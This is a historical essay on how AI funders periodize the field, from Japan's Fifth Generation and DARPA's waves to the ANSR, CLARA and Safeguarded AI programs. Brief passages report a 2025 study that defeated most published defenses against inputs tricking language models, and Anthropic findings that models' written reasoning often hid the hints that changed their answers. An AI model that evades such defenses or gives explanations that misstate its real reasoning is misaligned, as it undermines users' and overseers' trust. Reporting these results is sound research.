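Rule systems kept working in banks and insurance companies after governments stopped regarding them as the future of AI. Officials who fund research often divide the field into periods, saying that computing is entering a new generation, that AI is heading into a winter, or that the next wave is coming. An official who uses such a statement to set a budget is forecasting which methods will matter next, and researchers whose methods belong to the wrong period lose funding.

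### From computer parts to intelligence

By the 1970s the computer industry was numbering its machines by the parts inside them. The dates in this table are approximate.

| Generation | Dates | What set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1940s–1950s | Vacuum tubes |
| Second | Late 1950s–mid-1960s | Transistors |
| Third | Mid-1960s–early 1970s | Integrated circuits |
| Fourth | 1970s on | Thousands of transistors or more on one chip |
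| Fifth | Planned for the 1990s | Inference from stored knowledge |

An engineer could identify each of the first four generations of computers by its hardware. Japan's planners could have defined the fifth by even denser chips. They kept the numbering but defined the new generation by what the machines would do.

The name "fifth generation" made the ICOT planners' project sound like the next step in a reliable trend. Four improvements in components were decent evidence that a fifth was coming, but they were no evidence that computers would soon translate or converse, because nobody had defined the earlier generations by how well their machines could reason. ICOT's machines became about as fast as the planners had hoped, but they could not hold a conversation.

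The label also had influence in the United States. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged Americans to answer the Japanese challenge. DARPA's plan for Strategic Computing that year had "New-Generation Computing Technology" in its subtitle. Salisbury (*A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, 2020) argues that fear of Japan helped DARPA sell the program to politicians who already wanted to spend on technology. Congress still insisted on concrete objectives and milestones, which is one reason the plan had so many dates. By 1993 the program had cost more than $1 billion.

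But American interest in AI predated the label. In the summer of 1981, a few months before the Tokyo conference, a panel of civilian experts called the Defense Science Board ranked AI second among the technologies that might transform defense in the 1990s. The Japanese announcement probably affected the size and timing of the American program more than its direction, as it did in Britain.

The numbering more or less ended there. MITI's next large computing program, which began in 1992 and included neural networks, was called Real World Computing.

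### Forecasting a winter

The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, when several researchers held a panel at AAAI's annual meeting. They meant a chain reaction like a nuclear winter, in which pessimism would spread from researchers to the press, funders would cut their budgets, and serious research would stop. Drew McDermott of Yale University, who chaired the panel, described a worst case for five years later. In that scenario, Strategic Computing would have collapsed because its vehicles did not drive, the Fifth Generation would have made no progress, start-ups would have failed, and researchers would be hurriedly renaming their projects.

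McDermott's scenario was a better forecast than most of the official ones. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, DARPA canceled its autonomous vehicle in 1988, and many people who built rule systems stopped calling them AI. But it was too pessimistic about Japan, which kept funding the Fifth Generation until 1993, and research did not stop.

Forecasting an AI winter can help cause one, because an official who expects other funders to leave has a reason to leave first. But the label "winter" also covers events with other causes. Lisp machines failed mainly because ordinary workstations caught up with them, which would have happened even if enthusiasm for AI had lasted.

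Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the two major winters to 1974–80 and 1987–93 and lists several smaller ones, including DARPA's frustration with speech research at Carnegie Mellon University between 1971 and 1975. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, describe the same program as a success. In 1971 DARPA and the researchers agreed on a five-year target of building a system that could understand connected speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and less than 10 percent errors in meaning. The target did not specify a method. One Carnegie Mellon team built a system of cooperating programs that shared a data store called a blackboard, and another, led by James Baker and Raj Reddy, trained a hidden Markov model. A third system, Harpy, combined ideas from both and beat the target on time.

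Harpy handled only five speakers and a narrow range of sentences. It was still far from useful, and DARPA had some reason to be disappointed. But this supposed failure produced the statistical method that succeeded under Strategic Computing. A funder who thought of the whole period as a winter could easily have missed it.

### Schwartz waits for a wave

Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought the agency had been acting like a swimmer who chooses a destination and struggles toward it against the current. He said DARPA should "surf" instead of "dog paddle", watching for a good wave and riding it, and he did not think AI was the next wave.

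Schwartz's argument was partly about money. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japanese mainframes. DARPA's computing budget was tiny by comparison, so it could make a difference only in areas that were already making progress. Schwartz believed that machine intelligence was possible in principle, but that computers were too slow and the basic ideas too weak. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, and said that a government that lacks the right idea "can't create it by a crash program".

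Schwartz's reviews could be brutal. Before he visited Carnegie Mellon, he told the researchers to show what three years of Strategic Computing money had achieved. They prepared figures on their progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and natural language. After half an hour Schwartz said he saw no improvement, because he "didn't see any new ideas".

The AI and robotics budget fell by about a third between 1987 and 1989. The budget for expert systems rose from $3.6 million in 1986 to $5.2 million in 1988, but Schwartz then cut it even more deeply, to $3 million by 1990. Robert Simpson, one of the AI managers, opposed the cuts with a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or existed as prototypes, and argued that the price of one bomber would fund the field for a decade. Schwartz did not change his mind, but Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much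 of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

Schwartz cut only some of DARPA's AI work. He gave more money to speech recognition, despite what he had said in Pittsburgh, and to Navlab. He also started programs in machine learning, AI benchmarks and computer models of the brain. DARPA had commissioned a study of neural networks from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1987, and in 1988 it opened a two-year exploratory program. According to Alspector and Dietterich, the work went well enough to continue for eight years, and neural networks proved clearly better than the alternatives in tests on speech, sonar signals and military targets.

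Schwartz himself favored the wave of parallel computing. He had worked on a parallel machine at New York University and had first met DARPA when he applied for money to develop it, so he was not a neutral judge. He supported parallel computing more in his speeches than in his budgets. Spending on developing parallel machines stayed at around $20 million a year, and in 1989 the office had only $5 million to buy them for researchers, half as much as the year before. Thinking Machines, the best known of the parallel computing companies that DARPA supported, went bankrupt in 1994.

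Schwartz looks more prescient over a longer period, though for a reason he probably did not expect. In the 1990s other statistical methods overtook neural networks, which then had only two layers of adjustable weights, and DARPA's funding for neural networks declined. DARPA returned to them in 2009 with a program on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. In 2012 such a network won the main image recognition competition by a wide margin. Alspector and Dietterich think earlier researchers had failed to train deep networks largely because they lacked the computing power, which highly parallel graphics chips eventually supplied.

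Schwartz was therefore right that AI needed much faster parallel computers and new ideas, and he funded an early version of the method that won. But an agency that strictly followed his advice would have dropped neural networks in the late 1990s, when the field was least fashionable, and would have had no reason to return to them in 2009. His demand for new ideas was also a poor test, because the best work at Carnegie Mellon in 1987, in speech recognition, was making steady progress with an idea from the early 1970s.

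### DARPA's three waves

About thirty years later, DARPA adopted waves as its official way of explaining AI. The scheme's main author was John Launchbury, who directed the agency's Information Innovation Office, a successor to the one Schwartz had run. In a talk that DARPA (2017) published as an article, Launchbury divided the field by how its systems get their knowledge, and rated each kind of system on four abilities:

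| Wave | Perceiving | Learning | Abstracting | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted knowledge | Poor | None | None | Strong on narrow problems |
| Statistical learning | Strong | Strong | Very limited | Minimal |
| Contextual adaptation | Expected | Expected | Perhaps | Expected |

Handcrafted knowledge covers expert systems, chess programs and the tax software TurboTax. Statistical learning covers systems that recognize faces and voices, which Launchbury described as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". For instance, one network correctly identified an image of a panda, but labeled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after an engineer added a pattern too faint for people to notice.

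Contextual adaptation was the wave still to come, in which systems would build models to explain what they observe. Launchbury gave the example of handwriting, where a neural network needs 50,000 to 100,000 examples to learn to read digits well. An alternative is to give the computer a model of how a hand moves when it writes each digit. When a new image looks like either a four or a nine, the program picks the digit whose strokes would best reproduce it. It can learn a new character from one or two examples because it has to learn only the strokes.

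This example is closer to older work than the scheme suggests. DARPA's speech recognizers of the 1980s also picked the word whose model best matched the signal, and they already combined handcrafted lists of phones and pronunciations with probabilities from data. Launchbury meant roughly this kind of combination when he said that the first two waves had to come together.

The dates are a problem too. In *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), Peter Highnam, the agency's deputy director, assigned handcrafted knowledge to the 1960s through the 1980s and machine learning to the 1990s onward. By his dates, DARPA's own speech systems and its 1988 neural network program belong to the period of handcrafted rules. The dates better describe what was fashionable. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s drew nothing from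 statistics or probability.

### What AI Next paid for

In September 2018 DARPA used the three waves to launch AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion. Its announcement, DARPA (2018), presented contextual adaptation as the way past the limits of both earlier waves. In his Senate testimony the next March, *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, Highnam (2019) added an argument about who should pay. He said companies around the world were investing in machine learning, while DARPA was making it robust enough for defense and helping to bring about the next wave.

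The $2 billion was not all new money. According to Inside Defense, DARPA intended to spend it over five years and requested $409 million for AI research in fiscal year 2020. Five years at that rate comes to just over $2 billion, so the total seems to be close to DARPA's entire AI budget for the period. DARPA's *AI Next* describes the campaign as a portfolio of about 50 programs, many of them already running. The 2020 request was about 12 percent of DARPA's total budget, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) puts at $3.46 billion.

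Spending on AI did rise. VentureBeat (2020) reported that the request for the following year was $459 million. It described this as an increase from $50 million, but the earlier request suggests an increase of $50 million. Congress also added $40 million for AI to the agency's 2019 budget on its own initiative, probably responding as much to general excitement about AI as to DARPA's scheme.

The table below lists eight of the programs, with figures in millions of dollars. The figures come from two volumes of DARPA's budget request, *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) and *Defense Research Sciences* (2019). The volumes do not show which programs belonged to AI Next, so the selection follows the announcement, Alspector and Dietterich's list, and Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative*.

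| Program | Aim | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | Systems that give reasons for their conclusions | 17.4 | 18.8 | 26.1 |
| Assured Autonomy | Safety evidence for machines that learn | 15.7 | 17.5 | 25.6 |
| Accelerating AI | Faster approval of software and security clearances | – | – | 24.1 |
| RF Machine Learning Systems | Recognizing radio signals | 10.0 | 27.0 | 20.5 |
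| Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception | Resisting inputs designed to fool a system | – | 6.1 | 17.2 |
| Machine Common Sense | Everyday reasoning | – | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| Learning with Less Labels | Training with fewer labeled examples | – | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Communicating with Computers | Conversation with speech and gesture | 15.0 | 16.0 | 10.6 |

Only Explainable AI, Machine Common Sense and Communicating with Computers clearly aimed at the abilities that DARPA expected from the next wave. They accounted for $53 million of the $155 million that DARPA requested for the eight programs. Most of the rest went to making machine learning safer or cheaper, or to applying it. DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (July 2019) quoted Highnam as saying "We haven't completed the second wave", and two of the three aims he gave for the campaign concerned machine learning. That seems a sensible way to spend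 the money, though the campaign's name suggests a different focus.

DARPA also paid for small projects that had 18 months to show whether an idea was feasible, and funding was to start within three months of the call for proposals. These projects were easier to stop than the ten-year plans of the 1980s.

Highnam told the Senate that the real breakthrough in AI would not come until machines acquired common sense. Machine Common Sense tried two approaches, both similar to options Douglas Lenat had described in 1989. One was to build programs that learn about objects, places and people as infants do. The other was to assemble a store of common knowledge, partly by hand and partly by reading the web, and test it on questions from the Allen Institute for AI.

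Progress on such tests came mostly from outside the plan. In HellaSwag, which the institute and the University of Washington published in 2019, the test-taker chooses the most sensible ending to a short description of an everyday event. People scored above 95 percent, and the best programs of the time scored below 50. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4, a neural network trained mainly to predict text, scored 95 percent. HellaSwag does not cover all of common sense, but it was the kind of measurement DARPA had chosen.

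### The four limits in 2026

In 2018 DARPA listed four limits of machine learning systems: they need large amounts of good training data, do not adapt to changing conditions, offer few performance guarantees, and cannot explain their results to users. This was an implicit forecast that machine learning alone would not overcome these limits.

AI systems need far more training data than they used to. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. But Highnam had complained mainly about the cost of collecting, labeling and checking data, and a language model learns mostly from unlabeled text. A user can then give it a new task with a written instruction or a few examples. In January 2025, DeepSeek also showed that a model could learn to reason through trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, without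 worked solutions from people.

The limit still applies to activities that leave few records and have no checkable answers, such as commanding a fleet in battle.

**Changing conditions.** In 2018 Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, said of machine learning systems, "If you put new data into the database they'll start to fail" (Roll Call, *DARPA Chief Touts Artificial Intelligence Efforts*, 2018). That is no longer true in general. In each puzzle of the ARC-AGI-2 test, the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. When the test came out in March 2025, leading models scored below 5 percent, while people averaged 60 percent. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85 percent. Solving these puzzles takes an ability close to the one Launchbury had illustrated with handwriting.

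Adapting to a puzzle is easier than adapting to a changed world while people depend on the result. When a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked intersections. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they also sent confirmation requests to its remote staff, who received too many at once. Most language models also do not change their weights during use, so what a model works out in one session is lost unless other software saves it for the next.

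DARPA's complaint about guarantees remains largely valid. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested 12 published defenses against inputs that trick a language model into misbehaving. They designed attacks for each defense and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although the defenses' inventors had reported that hardly any attacks succeeded.

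Long experience can partly make up for the lack of guarantees. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had far fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same roads. That is strong evidence for ordinary days in those cities, but no one could have used it to predict the effect of the power failure. Developers can also check a single output, such as a proof or a program, with separate software, which gives a guarantee about that output but not about the network that produced it.

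The claim that machine learning systems cannot explain their results is now literally false. Launchbury wanted a system that could justify calling something a cat by pointing to its ears, paws and fur, and any leading model of 2026 can do that. It is harder to tell whether the explanation describes what produced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

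Another Anthropic study the same year traced how a smaller model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When researchers asked the model to explain its answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. MYCIN's explanations were crude, but they showed the rules it had actually used. Anthropic's tracing methods are also meant to show what a system actually did, though its researchers reported that they gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

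DARPA's explainable AI program studied how explanations affect users. In a 2021 review, its managers wrote that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that the explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for them to need the help.

### Did the third wave arrive?

The systems that now learn from a few examples and discuss their reasons are large neural networks, which DARPA assigned to the second wave. Their developers trained them on more data with more computing power, then refined them by trial and error. Few developers gave them explicit models, such as one of how strokes form a handwritten digit. The third wave has therefore so far been a poor forecast of methods.

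A defender of the scheme could reply that a network trained on trillions of words must have built internal models of the world, and that this is what Launchbury meant by systems that learn how their models should be structured. That may be right, but then the third wave is a set of abilities that people reached through statistical learning, so DARPA gave the Senate the wrong reason to look beyond machine learning. The reply also makes the forecast very hard to refute, because "third wave" covers both a capability and a method, and supporters can choose whichever one succeeds.

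The third wave can't be checked against dates, because Highnam's slides give its period only as "Emerging". DARPA set tests for some of the programs in AI Next, but its announcement gives no date or test for the wave as a whole. The Fifth Generation had a ten-year schedule and speed targets that outsiders could check, and it suffered in the press because of them. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* now carries a notice that the program is complete.

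### What the schemes are good for

Launchbury's scheme works well as a summary. *Three Waves of AI* (2016), a blog post on reinforcement learning, describes its writer's surprise at how closely the scheme matched the writer's own way of dividing the field. The post classes a system as handcrafted if experts write down most of its knowledge, so planning programs that use probabilities count as handcrafted. This test is more useful than a boundary by date because it shows whether a project will need experts' time or data.

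A simple scheme also helps people with different interests agree. Senators, generals and researchers could all support "the next wave" without defining it, just as officials and companies had supported the fifth generation. Such support can protect work that the market neglects. In 2018 companies had little reason to pay for research on safety evidence for military robots, but Assured Autonomy received funding as part of a new kind of AI.

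The main danger is that people assume each period's methods replaced those of the one before. Launchbury warned against this, calling handcrafted knowledge, the first wave, "still relevant" and pointing to a 2016 contest in which programs built with such techniques found security flaws in software. Arati Prabhakar's slides *Powerful But Limited*, from her time as DARPA's director, also describe the first wave as still advancing, but Highnam's slides gave it an end date.

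Forbus, in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, instead describes simultaneous revolutions in deep learning, reasoning, and knowledge graphs (large networks of linked facts). A funder who thinks this way has less reason to cut one approach when another does well. But this view doesn't help officials with fixed budgets decide which approach should get more money. DARPA's 1971 speech program dealt with this problem by setting a target and leaving the method open, so that rule-based and statistical systems could compete to meet it. For its next large investment in AI methods, a program called ANSR, DARPA chose in advance to combine the two.

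## Two current state programs: ANSR and Safeguarded AI

The American and British governments are now paying researchers to make AI trustworthy by adding explicit symbols to it. In June 2022 DARPA called for proposals for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), which combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, which surrounds AI systems with mathematical models and proofs. Both agencies want assurance, meaning evidence and argument that a system will behave as specified in the conditions it will meet. They also published goals that outsiders can check, as DARPA did in 1983.

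### The mission and the definition of trust

DARPA's planners again started from a military task. The call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), describes a machine, such as a drone, that scouts a crowded city by itself. A soldier would only mark the area. The machine would find its way around, tell friendly, hostile and neutral people apart, work out what they were doing, and build a shared map of the situation. It would also carry an "effects" payload, a term that covers weapons, and a person would supervise its use. Existing drones only sent back video for a soldier to interpret. The task closely resembles the last vision objective in the 1983 plan, which was reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1992. DARPA had dropped that objective in 1987.

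DARPA argued that neither of AI's two main traditions could do this alone. Neural networks did well on benchmarks but failed in unfamiliar surroundings, and people could not inspect their reasoning. Engineers could analyze and reuse hand-written rules and physical equations, but these worked poorly on raw camera images and did not cover unexpected events. The planners also gave up on writing down common sense, a problem their predecessors in 1983 had thought nearly solved. They cited Cyc, whose tens of millions of rules were still inadequate for many real tasks.

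DARPA's earlier Assured Autonomy program added monitors to neural networks without changing the networks. When a monitor detected a situation the network couldn't handle, the machine switched to a safe fallback. This prevented accidents, but a drone that keeps falling back never finishes its mission. Testing could also expose a defect in a network, but the only repair was more training, which might not fix it. DARPA therefore wanted to change the learning component itself.

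It defined a system as trustworthy if it met three conditions:

- It is robust to changes in its surroundings and to deliberate attempts to fool it.
- An assurance framework supports it by collecting and analyzing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

In the same document, DARPA informally described trust as confidence that a system can perform an "underspecified task". This fits awkwardly with the third condition, because nobody can write down everything a scout in a city should and should not do, and a system that follows an incomplete specification can be predictably wrong. DARPA dealt with part of the problem by asking teams to define an "assured region" of behavior, where they could show that the system met its specification, and to estimate the risk everywhere else. In the 1983 plan, DARPA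 made no comparable admission that some of a system's behavior would remain unproven.

### The hypothesis and the training loop

DARPA hypothesized that machine learning has several weaknesses because networks cannot take in background knowledge and because they treat each set of data as unrelated to the others, although in the real world one mechanism often produces many observations. It therefore expected a hybrid that acquired symbolic knowledge and reasoned with it at scale to be more robust, cope with new situations and provide evidence for assurance.

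The planners sketched a training loop to show how this might work:

1. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to fit the data.
2. A second program searches for a combination of simple building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data.
3. The training procedure combines the two representations and measures again how well they fit.
4. The steps repeat until the symbolic part stops changing.

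Suppose a drone has to learn how far cars travel after their drivers brake. In this invented example, it sees cars at 5, 10 and 15 meters per second stop after 2, 8 and 18 meters. A neural network can fit these points, but the points do not determine its prediction at 30 meters per second. If it continues the trend between the last two points, it will predict 48 meters. A search over formulas built from speed, constants and multiplication finds that the distance is 0.08 times the speed squared. This formula fits all three points and predicts 72 meters at 30 meters per second.

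The formula can also help train the network. Suppose the camera confuses two cars and records that a car with a speed of 12 took 20 meters to stop. Training on this bad reading would pull the network's predictions toward it. The formula gives 11.5 meters, so the next round of training can give the reading less weight.

The formula generalizes to new speeds but not to new road surfaces. If rain halves the tires' grip, the car at 30 meters per second needs 144 meters to stop, and the hybrid will be wrong by a factor of two unless someone has included road surface among the building blocks. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck remains, though it is smaller than in an expert system because people supply the blocks and a program finds the rule.

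DARPA offered two results as grounds for confidence. Anderson and colleagues built a learning system in 2020 whose policy was a short program that people could read and verify, and the system avoided crashes in an environment it had not seen. Gothoskar and colleagues used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percent over the baseline. Both were narrow laboratory results, and going from them to scouting a city is a much larger step than the planners' examples might suggest, as was going from MYCIN to a battle manager.

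### Does assurance need a hybrid?

A more general argument for hybrids does not depend on DARPA's hypothesis about accuracy. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encouraging a system to follow a rule and enforcing the rule. Penalties during training make violations rarer, but the network can still trade the rule off against other goals, and its future outputs are not guaranteed to follow it. A separate layer can instead check each output against a formal rule and reject or repair any that break it. A computer can check a rule only if someone has stated it precisely, so a system with this kind of guarantee must contain symbols as well as a network.

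The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous machines in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). He adds that trust in such a machine also depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, which checking its behavior does not cover. He sees a substantial gap between this vision and the current state of the art.

The argument about enforcement is sound, but it doesn't justify the deep integration DARPA asked for, because a checker outside the network can do the enforcing, whatever kind of network it is. DARPA wanted integration because it thought a checked but unreliable network would fall back too often to be useful. Whether integration makes the network more reliable is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how good ordinary networks become.

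The guarantee also covers only what happens after the network has turned the world into symbols. Marra and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its training data show only whether it should have stopped, the network can learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since either label produces the right action. If the same network is then used in an ambulance, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians even though every step of its logic is correct.

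Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. In a simpler case, a network sees three pictures of digits and is told only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every picture as zero. ANSR's training loop could settle on a shortcut too, because it stops when the symbols reproduce the data, whether or not they mean what the designers intended. The most direct remedy again relies on people, who would have to label the intermediate concepts, such as "pedestrian".

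The same limit applies to explanations. A hybrid can show which symbols led to its conclusion, as MYCIN could show its rules, but this does not explain how the network arrived at those symbols.

### Phases, targets and baselines

DARPA divided ANSR into three phases and told bidders to assume a start on 5 January 2023. The end dates below follow from that assumption.

| Phase | Length | Planned end | Work |
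|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | July 2024 | Separate abilities in game-like simulations, with perfect data or human guidance replacing the missing parts |
| 2 | 15 months | October 2025 | The complete mission, combining those abilities |
| 3 | 15 months | January 2027 | A live exercise at a military site, with feedback from soldiers |

The plan avoids some faults of the Autonomous Land Vehicle program. The teams test the abilities separately before combining them, and DARPA hired a separate team to attack the other teams' safety claims instead of relying on the builders' demonstrations.

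DARPA set two main numerical targets. The systems should improve tenfold on current baselines and lose less than 5 percent of their performance when testers change the scene, for instance by altering the types of people and vehicles or how they move. Neither target depends on a particular method, so both are better tests than the 1983 goal of 30,000 rules.

But the tenfold target is hard to interpret. DARPA assumed that the best systems, after moderate training, recognized objects in images and video with 60 percent accuracy and activities with 30 to 40 percent accuracy or less. Accuracy of 60 percent cannot increase tenfold. If DARPA meant a tenth of the errors, object recognition would have to reach 96 percent and activity recognition about 93 or 94 percent. The factor may instead apply to a measure of the whole mission, such as how complete the final map is.

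The baseline matters as much as the factor of improvement. Suppose a hybrid reaches 96 percent in the final exercise, and an ordinary network has meanwhile reached 90 percent. The hybrid makes a tenth as many errors as DARPA's baseline, but 40 percent as many as the ordinary network, so most of the improvement would have come without hybrids. The hypothesis can only be tested by comparing the hybrid with the best current network on the same mission. DARPA's testing team could run that comparison, because its job includes choosing the baselines.

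### The forecast about scaling

DARPA needed a reason to expect that larger networks would not solve these problems first. It wrote that industry's move toward models with hundreds of billions of parameters, or adjustable weights, was "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data they required. It also cited scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's errors to its size, data and computing and are fitted to experimental results. They show diminishing returns, since each further cut in errors by the same proportion takes several times more computing. In a press statement two days after the call, DARPA (2022) again described the needs of machine learning as "unsustainable".

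OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the best-known large model when DARPA was writing, on about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, released at the end of 2024, on nearly 50 times as many, and companies kept building larger data centers. The diminishing returns were real, but DARPA was wrong to infer that companies would stop paying for further scaling. The models became useful enough to sell, and better methods made training cheaper. DARPA gave no date by which the trend would end, so it could still end, but the forecast was wrong for the years in which ANSR would run.

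The planners of 1983 had made a similar mistake when they argued for special hardware and underestimated the progress of ordinary processors.

DARPA also claimed, more narrowly, that large models did not suit the military, which often has little data or computing power in the field and needs systems it can audit. This claim has held up better, since a drone over a city cannot count on a connection to a data center. But the Defense Department has bought large models anyway. According to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and equivalent contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Together, the four contracts are worth up to about 17 times ANSR's four-year budget.

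A program's existence shows only what officials believed when they funded it. Forecast International, which presents ANSR as a way to join the first two of DARPA's three waves, therefore goes too far when it argues that programs like ANSR show that confidence in neural networks is unfounded.

### What the teams have shown

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (September 2023) named the teams. Eight organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI, would develop algorithms, and four of them would also work on assurance. The company Systems & Technology Research would design the missions, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory would test the results.

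ANSR's budget was $9.6 million in fiscal year 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026, or about $47 million in all, according to figures Forecast International took from DARPA's budget book. The analysts attribute the drop in 2026 to a reorganization of the budget and probably to the program being almost finished. Strategic Computing's planners had asked for about $600 million over five years, when a dollar bought much more.

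No program-wide result is public as of early December 2026. The first two phases, each of which had to end with a demonstration, should be over. Even if the work began when DARPA announced the teams instead of in January 2023, the second phase would have ended around June 2026. Without program-wide results, outsiders can't tell whether ANSR has come near its targets, whereas they knew the speed of ICOT's machines as that project went along. The lack of results doesn't show that the systems failed, since the mission is sensitive and government programs often run late.

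Public descriptions of the work mostly cover its aims. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications* (2024), a survey, described the program as being in its early stages but said it had the potential to "revolutionize" military operations. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* puts the institute's share at $5.4 million and describes a framework called TrinityNS, but gives no test results. TrinityNS combines logic programming with foundation models, large general-purpose networks that other developers adapt to their own uses. At least one ANSR team is therefore building on the kind of model that DARPA had considered a dead end.

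### CLARA and a welding project

DARPA repeated the bet in February 2026 with Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA). Its program manager, Benjamin Grosof, has long worked on logic programming. DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes companies for attaching reasoning tools to a language model from outside, which it calls the "tack-on" approach. Grosof does not object to scaling as such.

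Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, told bidders that he wanted to put reasoning "throughout the guts of" machine learning. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions* (DARPA, 2026) gives a model that sends requests to an external reasoner as an example of what the agency does not want. Language models are allowed, but logic has to be part of their training as well as their use. Each team can receive at most $2 million over two years, and DARPA (2026) expected work to start on 22 June 2026.

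Some of CLARA's targets measure capability. The systems must make no more errors than the best existing ones and must be more reliable on the combined task. Other targets prescribe the method. By the second phase, each team must combine at least two kinds of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning, which a team could do without any gain in capability.

CLARA also requires computing time to stay manageable as the amount of knowledge grows, and Grosof's slides show why this is difficult. A system that reasons about 600 yes-or-no statements might have to store a probability for every combination of answers, or 2^600 numbers (more than 10^180). If the statements fall into 60 groups of 10 that do not affect one another, it needs only 60 × 2^10, or 61,440. Maintaining XCON had depended on the same kind of separation. When a bidder asked what happens if nobody knows the groups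 in advance, DARPA replied that learning them was one of the program's challenges, and that it did not accept that having to learn them would make the problem intractable again.

Grosof had given the example of a rule against choosing a target too close to a school bus. In another question, the bidder asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a system may accept a school bus in the target area. DARPA answered that the system should report its probabilities and how reliable they are. This helps an officer decide, but however good the system's logic is, someone still has to choose the threshold, and a proof that the system respects the threshold is no evidence that the threshold is right.

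Civilian agencies are also backing hybrid systems. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's effort to speed up science with AI, includes a hybrid project for factories. Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*, published in November 2026, describes two test cases, one in weld inspection at a small or medium-sized manufacturer in Pennsylvania and the other in rearranging the work on an assembly line at General Motors, which invested in the expert-system company Teknowledge in the 1980s.

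In the welding case, a network looks for defects in images, and a knowledge graph built from welding rules and standards links each defect to its possible causes. If the network detects porosity, or small holes in the weld, the system can follow the links to a cause such as moving the electrode too fast, then suggest a change for a person to check. Rules are promising here because written standards exist and a welder can test each suggestion. Part of the motive is that experienced welders are retiring, a concern familiar from the 1980s. The researchers expect a system that works in both companies to work in manufacturers of every size, but two cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

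### Safeguarded AI and the gatekeeper

Britain's program started from the argument about enforcement and did not modify the network. ARIA originally compared the program's aim to the safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Dalrymple, the program's first director, set out the plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024).

Dalrymple objected to companies relying on testing. Finding no unsafe answers to a large number of test questions gives little confidence that a model is safe, because users will ask other questions and build the model into larger systems. He wanted a guarantee that, for every starting condition in a defined set, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit.

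To provide it, he proposed a "gatekeeper" with three main elements:

- A world model describes mathematically the part of the world that the AI will affect.
- A specification states which outcomes are unacceptable and how improbable they must be.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI, acting in that world model, meets the specification.

AI systems would do much of the work of writing the models and searching for proofs, while people audited the models and specifications. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found a proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a small program that people have verified separately can do the checking.

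For example, suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes switching off a station to save money and relying on two reserve generators. The specification, adapted from one of Dalrymple's, allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful blackout that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing. The other numbers are invented. In the world model, each generator has between a 1 in 300 and a 1 in 200 chance of failing to start, independently of the other. The guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so the calculation uses the higher figure, which makes the chance that both fail 1/200 × 1/200, or 1 in 40,000. This is below the limit, so the verifier accepts the plan.

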